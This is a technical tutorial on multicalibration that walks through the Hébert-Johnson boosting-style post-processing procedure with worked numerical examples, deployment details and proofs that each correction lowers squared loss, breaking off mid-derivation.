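# Post-processing a predictor until it is multicalibrated: the Hébert-Johnson procedure and why squared loss does not increase

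## What multicalibration asks of a predictor

Multicalibration requires a predictor's probabilities to agree with the frequencies of actual outcomes, at every level of prediction, within each of a large collection of possibly overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed it as a fairness guarantee for machine learning in *Multicalibration* (2018), which followed a longer text, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). They also gave a procedure that repeatedly corrects an existing predictor until it meets the condition, with little or no loss of accuracy. The procedure resembles boosting, a machine learning technique that builds a strong predictor by adding up many small corrections, each found by a weak method that need only do a little better than guessing.

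### Predictors, true probabilities and squared loss

A predictor f takes the features of an individual x and returns a number f(x) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that some event will happen, such as an applicant repaying a loan or a patient having cancer. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The true probability p*(x) is the chance that y = 1 given those features.

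We never observe the true probability p*, only outcomes such as whether a borrower repays or defaults. The most obvious way to define a correct prediction is that it is close to p*, but no one can check this directly. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) starts from this difficulty.

The usual substitute is to score predictions against outcomes. Squared loss is the mean of (f − y)², which for 0/1 outcomes is the same thing as the Brier score, as *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) notes. To see how it relates to p*, write y − f as (y − p*) + (p* − f) and square:

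E[(f − y)²] = E[(y − p*)²] + 2E[(y − p*)(p* − f)] + E[(f − p*)²]

For any fixed x the factor (p* − f) is a constant, and (y − p*) averages to zero because p* is the mean of y. So the middle term vanishes. In the first term y behaves like a biased coin that lands on 1 with probability p*, and the variance of such a coin is p*(1 − p*). That leaves

E[(f − y)²] = E[(f − p*)²] + E[p*(1 − p*)]

The first part is the excess squared error, which a better predictor can reduce. The second part depends only on p*, so no predictor can change it. For an individual with p* = 0.7 and a prediction of 0.5, the expected squared loss is 0.25, of which 0.04 is excess and 0.21 is irreducible.

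Because of this split, any change to f that lowers squared loss lowers the excess squared error by exactly the same amount, so one can tell which of two predictors is closer to p* without knowing p*. But, as Gopalan and Hu point out, one cannot tell from a large loss alone whether the outcomes are close to coin flips or follow a fixed rule too complex for the model to learn.

### Accuracy, calibration and multicalibration

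A predictor is accurate in expectation on a group S of individuals, to within α, if its average prediction over S differs from the average of p* over S by at most α. Membership of S depends only on features, so the average of p* over S equals the expected average outcome there, and we can test the condition with a sample of outcomes. The same holds for any subset of S defined by the features and the predictions, so everything below works with y in place of p*.

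Getting the average prediction right over S is a weak requirement. Suppose S has two equal parts, f predicts 0.3 for one and 0.7 for the other, and the event happens half the time in both. The average prediction is right, but every prediction is off by 0.2, and f distinguishes between two groups that have the same event rate. Calibration rules this out by requiring that, among the members of S who receive the prediction v, the average outcome is v. For example, it should rain on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast of rain.

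A predictor is multiaccurate if it is accurate in expectation on every group in a collection C, and multicalibrated if it is calibrated on every group in C. An intermediate condition requires multiaccuracy on C and calibration over the population as a whole. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) study how much data this condition takes.

Multicalibration requires calibration on many groups because a predictor can be calibrated on a single group and still be badly wrong about its members. As Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out, a predictor that gives every member of a group the group's average can be perfectly calibrated on it, at the expense of the qualified members. Suppose half the members of a group S have p* = 1, the other half have p* = 0, and the predictor gives everyone 1/2. The average outcome among those who receive this prediction is 1/2, so the predictor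 is perfectly calibrated on S, but it is wrong by 1/2 for every member. Its squared loss on S is 0.25, and all of that loss is excess because p*(1 − p*) is zero for everyone. If these are loan applicants, the half who are certain to repay get the same score as the half who are certain to default.

Now suppose C contains both S and its qualified half, S′. Everyone in S′ has the prediction 1/2 and the outcome 1, so the predictor has a bias of 1/2 on S′. Calibration on S′ requires f to equal 1 there. Calibration on S then requires f to equal 0 on the other half. If f gave anyone in that half a 1, the average outcome among members of S with that prediction would be below 1. If f gave them any lower value, every member of S with that value would have the outcome 0, so the value must be 0. With these two groups in C, the only perfectly multicalibrated predictor on S is therefore p*.

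A level set consists of all individuals whose predictions fall in the same narrow interval of width λ. A category is the part of one group that lies in one level set. In the toy case, the violation occurs in S′, which is itself a category.

Such differences occur in deployed systems. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) cites 2019 work by Obermeyer and colleagues on software that selects high-risk patients for extra care. The software's calibration error differed by race. When a system offers care to patients who score above a threshold, such a difference can make access to care unequal.

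### Which groups, and why not all of them

The 2018 paper is concerned with bias introduced by analysing the data, rather than bias in the data itself. Even with accurate records, a learner that minimises average loss can achieve a low loss by predicting accurately for the majority and giving everyone in a poorer minority the same low probability of repaying a loan. Qualified members of the minority then get no loans, and the group becomes even more under-represented among borrowers.

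Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider a learner who delivers a predictor and an auditor who later finds, as more outcomes come in, a group that did better than predicted. The learner may have been lazy, or the group may just have been lucky. They hold the learner responsible for every group that somebody could have identified efficiently from the data at hand. So C should contain every group whose membership some bounded computation can decide, such as every group defined by a combination of a few yes/no features or by a small decision tree. C can be enormous, and can include many overlapping subgroups of a protected group that nobody thought to name in advance. A richer class of computations gives a stronger guarantee.

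Calibration on every subset would require f(x) = p*(x) for each individual, because a single individual counts as a subset. A small sample cannot support that, since it contains at most one or two outcomes for any given person and none for most. The paper therefore adopts a compromise between protecting a few large groups and predicting perfectly for each individual.

How far a multicalibrated predictor can be from p* depends on the collection C. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Each individual has k yes/no features, all combinations are equally common, and the outcome is 1 exactly when the number of yeses is odd. For each feature, C contains the group of individuals with a yes for that feature. If k is at least 2, half of each group has outcome 1, so a predictor that gives everybody 1/2 is perfectly multicalibrated. Yet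 every p* is 0 or 1, and the predictor's excess squared error is 1/4. The same holds if C includes groups defined by several features, as long as each group leaves out at least one feature. As in the toy case, the collection is too weak to separate the two halves.

The available features also limit what multicalibration can achieve. If the lender knows only whether an applicant belongs to S, then p* as defined here is 1/2 for everyone in S, and the flat prediction is already the best possible. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede this, and also that p* may reflect past injustice, such as lower salaries from historical discrimination, in which case deliberately departing from p* may be fairer. They think multicalibration fits best where the individual is owed an accurate prediction. Their example is a company that predicts genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common in the Ashkenazi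 population than elsewhere, and lowering those predictions to equalise error rates between populations would help nobody. But the company should not rely on ancestry alone either, and multicalibration requires it to look for differences in risk within each population.

### Three forms of the definition

Exact multicalibration cannot be achieved with finite data, so every usable definition allows some error, and definitions differ in where they allow it. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) notes that the literature causes confusion by using the same name for all the variants. Three of these variants matter for what follows.

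In the original definition, a predictor is α-calibrated on a group S if we can exclude at most an α share of S so that, for every v, the average of p* among the remaining members with prediction v is within α of v. The predictor is α-multicalibrated if this holds for every group in C. Its average prediction on each whole group is then within 2α of the group's average p*, because the excluded members and the remaining members each contribute at most α to the error.

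Some categories hold too few people to estimate, so the definition leaves them out. There are 1/λ level sets, so ignoring every category with less than an αλ share of its group leaves out at most α of the group. The groups must also be large enough to show up in a sample, so the guarantee covers only those with at least a share γ of the population. With α = λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the cutoff is 1% of a group, and the smallest category that still counts holds one in 2,000 people in the population.

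**The form with test functions** replaces groups by functions c(x, f(x)), which take the features and the prediction and return a number between −1 and 1. The condition is that

|E[c(x, f(x))(y − f(x))]| ≤ a tolerance

for every c in a chosen class. In words, no test in the class correlates noticeably with the residual y − f. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, use this form because a neural network can then play the part of the test. A test that equals 1 on a category and 0 elsewhere brings back the earlier picture: the left side becomes the category's share of the population times its bias. Nothing is set aside here, but the condition loosens as the category shrinks. To catch a bias of 0.1 in the one-in-2,000 category above, the tolerance has to be 0.00005; in general it has to be α²λγ.

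The choice of tests also determines how strong the condition is. Tests that ignore the prediction give multiaccuracy. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) defines increasingly strong conditions by multiplying each group's test by a function of the prediction. It starts with polynomials of rising degree, then allows all functions without steep jumps, and finally uses the indicators of prediction intervals, which give full multicalibration. Writing a group as a 0/1 function or as a test equal to +1 inside and −1 outside makes little difference, because the errors agree up to a factor of 3 once the class contains the constant function, according to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026).

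**Worst-group ECE** adds the biases up. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the absolute bias at each prediction value, averaged with the share of individuals at that value as the weight. For a group g, with g(x) = 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, the corresponding quantity is

Σ_v |E[g(x) · 1{f(x) = v} · (y − v)]|

where the indicator 1{f(x) = v} is 1 when the prediction is v and 0 otherwise. The multicalibration error is the largest such sum over all groups in C, and the requirement is that it be at most ε. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) adopts this as the common measure in which to compare earlier results.

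Worst-group ECE is a case of the second form. Gopalan and Hu prove that ECE equals the largest correlation with the residual among functions of the prediction with values between −1 and 1. The best such function is +1 where the average outcome is above the prediction and −1 where it is below, so biases of opposite sign cannot cancel. Multiplying this function by the group's indicator gives a function whose correlation with the residual is the sum above. A bound on each category separately is weaker, because with 1/λ level sets the biases can add up to 1/λ times the tolerance, plus an error of about λ from treating all predictions in an interval as equal.

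Converting between the original form and worst-group ECE requires much smaller parameters in one direction than in the other. If f is α-multicalibrated in the original sense, every group of share at least γ has an ECE of at most 2α, and a smaller group cannot contribute more than its own share, which is below γ. So α and γ of order ε are enough for a worst-group ECE of ε, and *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* converts the 2018 result this way. In the other direction, a worst-group ECE of ε allows an average bias of ε/γ inside a group of share γ. Ensuring that no more than an α share of that group has a bias above α requires ε ≤ α²γ. With the numbers used above, this bound is 0.0005, and an ε of 0.1 would guarantee nothing about a group that makes up 5% of the population.

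ECE can also change sharply when predictions barely move, as Gopalan and Hu illustrate with what is in effect the toy case. The flat prediction of 1/2 has an ECE of zero. If the predictions move slightly in the right direction, to 0.501 for those with outcome 1 and 0.499 for those with outcome 0, the ECE jumps to 0.499, while squared loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.249. Grouping predictions into intervals does not fix this. With an odd number of equal intervals, the two values share a level set and the measured error is near zero, but with an even number, a boundary falls at 1/2 and the error is close to 1/2. Measured calibration error therefore depends partly on the choice of λ, which squared loss does not involve.

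## Running the procedure step by step

The procedure looks for a category in which the average prediction and the average outcome disagree, shifts the predictions there by the difference, and looks again. It is Algorithm 3.2 in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* and, in a cleaner form, Algorithm 1 in the 2018 version. To post-process an existing predictor f0 we need a calibration sample, meaning labelled data that played no part in training f0. The steps are then:

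1. Choose the group collection C, the tolerance α and the interval width λ. Set f equal to f0.
2. Take a group S from C and one of the intervals, and form the category of all members of S whose current prediction lies in that interval. If the category holds less than an αλ share of S, skip it.
3. Compute the average prediction v̄ in the category and estimate the average outcome r.
4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add r − v̄ to the prediction of everyone in the category.
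5. Clip any prediction that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearer end.
6. Go on to the next group and interval, and keep making passes through all of them until a full pass produces no correction.
7. Replace each prediction by the average prediction in its level set, and output the result.

### How the steps work

In step 1, the paper sets f to 1/2 for everyone because it presents the procedure as a way to learn a predictor from scratch. To bring in an existing model h, it adds the level sets of h to C as extra groups and still starts from 1/2. A predictor calibrated on those level sets cannot be much less accurate than h. Starting from the existing predictor f0 is more direct, and later descriptions do this, including *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023).

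With λ = 0.1, a prediction of 0.5 belongs to the interval [0.5, 0.6). Hébert-Johnson and colleagues usually think of λ as about the same size as α. A smaller λ lets the final predictor take more distinct values, but it creates more categories, each with fewer people.

Without the size cutoff, the procedure would adjust predictions in response to chance variation. Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, ran it on US census survey data without a cutoff, requiring calibration in every nonempty category. The smallest group in their datasets had about 30 members on average, which over their ten intervals is about three people per category. The average outcome among three people can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so almost any prediction is a violation at their tolerance of 0.01. They reasoned that allowing exceptions for an α share of a group would mean testing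 every subset of it. The cutoff avoids that search because it already determines which members to leave out.

Only the estimate r requires outcomes. We can compute a category's size and average prediction from people whose outcomes we do not know, and the paper assumes such people are easy to sample.

The paper also restricts how the procedure accesses outcomes, so that it can safely reuse one sample for many comparisons. The procedure submits v̄ as a guess. If the guess is within α/2 of the true average, the answer is always a tick, and nothing changes. If it is off by more than α, the answer is always a number r. In between, either answer is possible. Any r returned is within α/4 of the true average, so every shift goes in the right direction.

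Step 4 shifts every prediction in the category by the same amount, so the differences between them remain. For example, if a category contains predictions of 0.51 and 0.58 and needs a shift of +0.05, they become 0.56 and 0.63, which lie in different level sets. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) has a variant that avoids such splits. It rounds f0 to a grid of values at the start, and each correction replaces the category's common value with the average outcome, rounded to the same grid.

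Clipping can leave a small error. Suppose a category has equal numbers of people with predictions of 0.02 and 0.08, and their average outcome is 0.01. The shift is −0.04, which moves the higher prediction to 0.04 and the lower one to −0.02. Clipping raises the lower one to 0, so the new average prediction is 0.02 instead of 0.01. If the remaining error exceeds the tolerance, a later pass corrects the category again.

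Correcting one group can create a violation in another that has already passed, so the procedure may stop only after a full pass through the groups with no corrections. The code that Halevy and colleagues published can stop too early because it picks a group at random each time and stops once the number of consecutive draws without a correction equals the number of groups. The same group can be drawn repeatedly, so if one of three groups still has a violation, three draws miss it with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%.

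The final averaging, in step 7, gives everyone in a level set the same prediction, whatever groups they belong to. This changes each prediction by at most λ, so the guarantee weakens from α to α + λ, or 2α if λ = α.

### A worked example

Two overlapping groups A and B divide a population into four cells of equal size. The true probability is 0.8 for people in both groups and 0.4 for people in exactly one. Among people in neither group, half have a true probability of 0.2 and half have 0.6. The collection C consists of A, B and the whole population. The base predictor assigns 0.5 to everyone, which is the paper's starting point. We set α = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, and assume that we know every average exactly.

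When there are several violations, the steps above do not specify which to correct first. Here we always correct the category with the largest product of population share and squared bias. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* uses the same rule, as do Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. The next section proves that the correction lowers squared loss by this product.

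At the start, the average outcome over the whole population is 0.5, so there is no violation for the population as a whole. In A the average outcome is 0.6, the mean of 0.8 and 0.4, and the same is true in B. The two violations are the same size, and we begin with A.

| Correction | Group | Interval | Shift | A and B | A only | B only | Neither | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
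| Start (f0) | – | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | A | 0.5–0.6 | +0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.245 |
| 2 | B | 0.6–0.7 | +0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.235 |
| 3 | A | 0.6–0.7 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| 4 | Everyone | 0.5–0.6 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| True probability | – | – | – | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 or 0.6 | 0.21 |

After correction 1, the only members of B with a prediction of 0.6 are those who are also in A. Their average outcome is 0.8, so correction 2 raises their predictions by 0.2. Only the A-only cell is still at 0.6. Its average outcome is 0.4, so correction 3 lowers its predictions by 0.2. The B-only cell and the people in neither group still have a prediction of 0.5. Their average outcome is 0.4, so correction 4 lowers both cells by 0.1. The category "everyone at 0.5" was not a violation at the start, and became one only when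 correction 1 moved the members of A out of it. Another pass finds no violations, and the final averaging changes nothing because predictions within each level set are already equal.

Correction 1 moves the prediction for the A-only cell from 0.5 to 0.6, further from the true probability of 0.4, so the excess squared error there rises from 0.01 to 0.04. Total loss still falls, because the excess error for people in both groups drops by more, from 0.09 to 0.04. Each correction is right on average for its category but can be wrong for any part of it. If we stopped after one or two corrections, total loss would be lower than for f0, but a quarter of the population would have worse predictions. Correction 3 repairs this, which is why A appears twice in the table with shifts in opposite directions.

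The final predictor also does not separate the people in neither group whose true probability is 0.2 from those whose true probability is 0.6. It gives them all 0.4, so each prediction is off by 0.2. No group in C contains one half of these people without the other, so the errors cancel in every category that includes them. These errors account for the whole gap between the final loss of 0.22 and the irreducible 0.21. If C also had a group containing only the 0.6 half, the procedure would find the error and correct it.

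Fedorova and colleagues found a cancellation of this kind in real data. They had already multicalibrated a predictor of whether a language model's answer is correct, using question topics as the groups. On computer-security questions with predictions between 70% and 80%, the average prediction was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct, so the topic showed hardly any bias. But when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% for the rest.

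If C contained only A and B, and not the set of everyone, no category would include the people in neither group. They would keep the prediction of 0.5 although their average outcome is 0.4, and the final loss would be 0.2225.

### The multiaccuracy loop that came first

People in both A and B end up with a prediction of exactly 0.8, even though the intersection of A and B is not in C. The procedure can correct them separately, which a loop that ignores level sets cannot do, because correction 1 gave the members of A a different prediction, so "B at 0.6" contains only the intersection.

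The procedure descends from a loop of this kind in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2009), which used it to prove a result in complexity theory. For any function g with values between −1 and 1, however complicated, there is a fairly simple function h that no test in a given class can distinguish from g by more than ε. The loop starts with h = 0 and searches for a test, or the negative of a test, whose correlation with g − h exceeds ε. It adds ε times that test to a running sum and sets h to the sum clipped to the allowed range. It repeats this until no such test remains, which takes at most 1/ε² additions.

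These tests ignore the current value of h, so when g is p* and the tests are groups, the result is multiaccuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues credit the 2009 paper with this algorithm and present a version for groups as a warm-up. Their version subtracts the average prediction from the average outcome over a whole group, then adds the difference to the prediction for each member.

On the four cells, with a very small tolerance, the multiaccuracy loop settles at about 0.7 for people in both groups, 0.5 for A only, 0.5 for B only and 0.3 for neither. The averages over everyone, over A and over B are correct. But only 40% of the people with a prediction of 0.5 have the outcome, so the predictor is not calibrated. Its squared loss is 0.23, compared with 0.22 above. The loop adds the same amount to every member of a group, so being in A raises the prediction by 0.2 whether or not the person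 is also in B. The actual outcome rate is 0.4 higher for people in A than for people outside it among members of B, and on average no different among everyone else.

### How the order of corrections affects the result

In the four-cell example, the order in which we visit the groups and intervals affects only the number of corrections. If we visit the group of everyone first, then A, then B, and go through each group's intervals from low to high, we need five corrections instead of four and end with the same predictions.

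In other cases the final predictor depends on the order of the updates. Suppose f0 predicts 0.3 for half the population and 0.7 for the other half, and a group G contains half of the people with each prediction. Outside G the predictions are exactly right. Inside G, people with a prediction of 0.3 have a true probability of 0.7, and vice versa. The collection C consists of the whole population and G. The squared loss of f0 is 0.29.

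If we check the whole population first, we find an average outcome of 0.5 at both prediction values, and the procedure changes every prediction to 0.5. G then passes too, because its average outcome is also 0.5, and the run ends with a squared loss of 0.25.

If we begin with G, its members at 0.3 move to 0.7, where the rest of G already is. The average outcome for G at 0.7 is now 0.5, so the next correction moves all of G to 0.5. People outside G keep their correct predictions, and the loss is 0.23.

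Both results are perfectly multicalibrated on C, so the definition does not distinguish the better one. Choosing the correction with the largest product of share and squared bias means starting with G, which leads to a loss of 0.23. The best answer would swap the two values inside G and lower the loss to 0.21, but this rule does not find it. Fedorova and colleagues call the sequence of corrections a patching path. Adding informative groups to C can change the path, and they find that doing so is not guaranteed to lower the final error.

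### What one deploys

The corrections have to work for people outside the calibration sample, so we need to store them as rules. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe the result as a circuit, a chain of units with one for each correction. Each unit contains an interval, a shift and a test for membership in a group. If a person belongs to the group and their current prediction lies in the interval, the unit adds the shift. Otherwise it leaves the prediction unchanged.

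The deployed predictor therefore consists of f0 and an ordered list of corrections. Halevy and colleagues point out that the published pseudocode does not output this list, so anyone who implements it literally gets corrected predictions for the data at hand but cannot score a new person. Their code saves each correction as it is made and later applies the corrections one at a time, in order. The R package that mlr-org documents fits a model in each round, and it likewise stores the initial predictor along with cumulative lists of the fitted models and the parts of the data they apply to.

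For the four cells, the list consists of the group, interval and shift columns of the table above. Take a new person who belongs to A but not to B:

- The base predictor gives 0.5.
- Correction 1 applies, because the person is in A and 0.5 lies in its interval. The prediction becomes 0.6.
- Correction 2 does not apply, because the person is not in B.
- Correction 3 applies, because the person is in A and the prediction is now 0.6. It becomes 0.4.
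- Correction 4 covers everyone, but only at predictions from 0.5 to 0.6, so it does not apply.

The person gets 0.4, as in the last step of the run. Correction 3 refers to a prediction of 0.6, which does not occur in f0. That value exists only between corrections 1 and 3, so the replay has to recreate it. The next table shows what happens to the four cells if we apply the same corrections in other ways.

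| How we apply the four corrections | A and B | A only | B only | Neither | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order, on current predictions | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Matching intervals to f0's predictions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.245 |
| One total shift per group, no intervals | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.255 |
| In reverse order | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.26 |

If we match the intervals to f0's original predictions, we lose most of the improvement, because f0 predicts 0.6 for nobody and corrections 2 and 3 never apply. If we drop the intervals and add up the shifts for each group, the loss is higher than f0's loss of 0.25. Applying the corrections in reverse order is even worse, because correction 4 then comes first and moves everyone to 0.4, which is outside the intervals of the other corrections. Exchanging only corrections 2 and 3 gives an equally bad result.

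It is easy to match intervals to f0's predictions by mistake. In their main text, Halevy and colleagues describe each correction as applying to people whose initial predictions lie in the interval, but in the appendix they describe replaying the corrections in order. The two descriptions can give different predictors once a correction moves someone into another interval.

We have to clip at the same points as in the original run. Suppose a person's prediction is 0.95 and the list first adds 0.1 and later subtracts 0.1. If we clip after each correction, the prediction goes to 1 and then to 0.9. If we clip only at the end, it returns to 0.95. The 2009 loop keeps an unclipped running sum, so an implementer who mixes the two methods will get wrong predictions near 0 and 1.

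Rounding can cause similar trouble. If the deployed code computes with a different precision, a prediction on the edge of an interval, such as 0.6 in the example, may fall on either side of that edge. The deployed predictor also includes the table of averages from step 7, which has one value per interval, at most 1/λ values, and which we apply after the last correction.

The list also depends on the f0 that produced it. If someone retrains the base predictor, people enter the chain with different predictions. The old corrections may then apply to people they were not estimated for, so the new f0 needs a new run of the procedure.

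## Why each correction lowers squared loss

In the four-cell example, every correction lowered squared loss, although some people's predictions got worse. A few lines of algebra show why the loss falls with any base predictor and any data, as long as the estimates are accurate.

### The gain from one shift

Take a category that holds a share m of the population, and let ν be its mean residual, the average of y − f over its members. Now add the same amount δ to every prediction in the category. For each person,

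(y − f)² − (y − f − δ)² = 2δ(y − f) − δ²

The average of the right-hand side over the category is 2νδ − δ². Predictions outside the category stay as they were, so squared loss over the whole population falls by

m(2νδ − δ²)

The members of the category can have different predictions, because the correction shifts every prediction by the same δ. Excess squared error falls by the same amount as squared loss, since the two differ by a constant. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an equivalent proof in terms of the distance from f to p*.

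A correction lowers squared loss if the shift δ has the same sign as the bias ν and is less than twice as large. The gain is zero at δ = 0 and δ = 2ν, and largest at δ = ν, where it equals mν². If the shift misses the bias by η, the gain is m(ν² − η²), so a shift of half the bias or one and a half times the bias achieves three quarters of the maximum gain.

For the four cells, the formula gives the following gains.

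| Correction | Category | Share m | Mean residual ν | Gain mν² | Squared loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A at 0.5 | 1/2 | +0.1 | 0.005 | 0.245 |
| 2 | B at 0.6 | 1/4 | +0.2 | 0.01 | 0.235 |
| 3 | A at 0.6 | 1/4 | −0.2 | 0.01 | 0.225 |
| 4 | Everyone at 0.5 | 1/2 | −0.1 | 0.005 | 0.22 |

The corrections reduce squared loss by 0.03 in total. The base predictor had only two violations, and correcting each would have reduced the loss by 0.005, so we could not have predicted the total from them. Most of the reduction came from categories that did not exist until an earlier correction moved people between level sets.

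Without groups, the total reduction in squared loss is known in advance. *Uncertain*, Roth's draft textbook on uncertainty estimation, considers calibrating a predictor with finitely many values over the population as a whole. This takes a single step, which replaces each value with the average outcome among the people who receive it and lowers squared loss by exactly the average squared bias. *Agnostic Learning, Multicalibration, and Omniprediction*, lecture notes by Kanade (2026), states that this reduction is at least the square of the ECE. Recalibrating a predictor with an ECE of 0.1 therefore lowers its squared loss by at least 0.01.

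### Clipping

Clipping a prediction that a shift has pushed below 0 or above 1 lowers its squared error, because 1 is closer to both possible outcomes than any prediction above 1, and 0 is closer to both than any negative prediction. With clipping, the reduction in squared loss is therefore at least m(2νδ − δ²).

Clipping can reduce squared error further, even when it leaves the average prediction slightly wrong. In an earlier example, a category had equal numbers of people at 0.02 and 0.08, and an average outcome of 0.01. Suppose everyone's true probability is 0.01. Without clipping, the shift of −0.04 would lower the category's mean squared error by 0.0016. With clipping, the lower prediction ends at 0 instead of −0.02, and the error falls by 0.0020. The average prediction is then 0.01 too high, but the lower prediction is closer to the true probability than it would be without clipping.

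### The smallest possible gain

The procedure never sees ν itself, only an estimate r of the average outcome. Under the rules described earlier, it changes a category only if the average prediction is off by at least α/2, and r is then within α/4 of the true average. So |ν| is at least α/2 and |η| is at most α/4, and each correction gains at least

m(α²/4 − α²/16) = 3mα²/16

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* states a smaller minimum, mα²/16, because of an algebra error in the proof of its Lemma 3.6. The middle line of the proof expands 2(ν − η)ν − (ν − η)² to ν² + νη − η², but the νη terms should cancel, leaving ν² − η². At |ν| = α/2 and |η| = α/4, the extra νη term can be as low as −α²/8, which reduces the coefficient from 3/16 to 1/16. The printed bound is still true, but it is a third of what the correct expansion gives.

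With α = λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the smallest category that the procedure may correct holds one in 2,000 people, and the guaranteed reduction in squared loss from correcting it is just under one millionth. Every correction lowers squared loss by at least this fixed amount, and squared loss cannot go below zero, so the procedure must end.

The same formula covers the variant that rounds each category's new value to a grid. If the grid points are a distance s apart, rounding adds an error of at most s/2, so the correction lowers squared loss by at least m(ν² − s²/4). Roth proves this bound and chooses s small enough that every correction the procedure makes still lowers the loss.

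The argument so far concerns loss over the population. The same algebra holds on the calibration sample, where the shift is always exact because r is the sample's own average. Every correction therefore lowers loss on the sample, whether or not it lowers loss over the population, so falling sample loss is no evidence against overfitting. Suppose the true bias ν in a category is 0.02, but by chance the sample shows 0.07. Shifting by 0.07 lowers the category's squared error on the sample by 0.0049. In the population, the same shift overshoots by 0.05 and raises the category's squared error by 0.0021.

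### Corrections with a test function

An auditor may return something other than a category, such as the output of a trained model. Let c be any function of the features and the prediction with values between −1 and 1, and let κ = E[c(y − f)] be its correlation with the residual. Replace f by f + κc and expand the square as before:

E[(y − f − κc)²] = E[(y − f)²] − 2κ² + κ²E[c²]

Since c² is at most 1, the last term is at most κ², so squared loss falls by at least κ². Clipping the result back to the range from 0 to 1 cannot increase squared loss. Błasiok and colleagues call this the key observation behind essentially all earlier boosting-style algorithms for multicalibration.

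We do not need to know κ exactly. A step of size t lowers the loss by 2tκ − t²E[c²], which is positive for every t strictly between 0 and 2κ. Kanade uses this with a weak agnostic learner, an algorithm that finds a function with a guaranteed correlation β whenever the class contains one that correlates more strongly. A step of size β then lowers the loss by at least β², even if the function's correlation is greater than β.

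This general step is too small for a category. If c is 1 on the category and 0 elsewhere, then κ = mν, so the step shifts the predictions by mν instead of ν. For correction 1 in the table above, it shifts them by 0.05 and lowers the loss by 0.00375, whereas the full shift of 0.1 lowers it by 0.005. In a category that contains only one person in 2,000 and has a bias of 0.1, the general step shifts the predictions by 0.00005 and achieves about a thousandth of the available gain. The best step size is κ/E[c²], which equals ν for a category.

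If adding κc to a predictor lowers its loss by at least κ², and no such addition lowers it by more than a small amount ε, then no test has a correlation above √ε. Błasiok and colleagues apply this to neural networks. Correcting a network of n nodes with a test computed by k nodes gives a network of n + k + 2 nodes. The lowest loss a network can achieve never rises with its size and lies between 0 and 1, so adding k + 2 nodes can lower it noticeably at only a few sizes. At every other size, a network that comes close to the lowest loss must be nearly multicalibrated against tests with k nodes. Their theorem assumes that training gets close to the lowest possible loss, but does not establish this for any actual training method.

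### Two guarantees that are easy to confuse

If we start from f0 and the estimates are accurate, each correction lowers squared loss, so the predictor has a lower loss than f0 from the first correction onward. This is true for any collection C, no matter when we stop.

The second guarantee is Theorem 5.1 in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. If we add the level sets of f0 to C as extra groups, any predictor that is α-multicalibrated on this larger collection has a squared loss at most 6α above that of f0, whatever the starting point. The paper's own procedure starts from 1/2 for everyone, so it needs this guarantee.

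Descriptions of the result often confuse a guarantee of no loss in accuracy with one that allows some loss. In their introduction, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues promise a multicalibrated predictor at least as accurate as the base predictor, but their theorem allows accuracy to worsen by up to 6α. Błasiok and colleagues credit them with a way to post-process any predictor so that squared loss only decreases, which is correct when the procedure starts from f0.

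If we start from 1/2 and leave out the extra groups, we can end with a higher loss than f0, as in the earlier parity example. There, the outcome is 1 when a person has an odd number of yeses, and C contains one group for each feature. Suppose f0 is perfect, with a loss of 0. The procedure makes no corrections whether it starts from f0 or from 1/2, so it ends with a loss of 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. If we add the two level sets of f0 to C, the run from 1/2 reproduces f0, because everybody in one set has the outcome 1 and everybody in the other has the outcome 0.

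The bound of 6α is loose. In the four-cell example α was 0.05, so the bound allows an increase of 0.3, which is more than the loss of predicting 1/2 for everyone. To guarantee an increase of at most 0.01, we would need α to be about 0.0017. But the theorem lets us compare with many predictors at once. If we add the level sets of a family of candidate models to C, the final predictor's squared loss is at most 6α higher than that of the best candidate, even if we do not know which one is best. We can also start from f0, which by itself only gives a comparison with f0.

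### Loss falls by the squared change in predictions

Theorem 5.1 follows from Lemma 5.2 in the same paper, which compares f0 with any predictor f that is calibrated on the level sets of f0. In the exact case, f0 has a single value on each of its level sets, and f is perfectly calibrated there. So among the people to whom f0 gives v and f gives u, the average outcome is u. Write y − f0 as (y − f) + (f − f0) and square:

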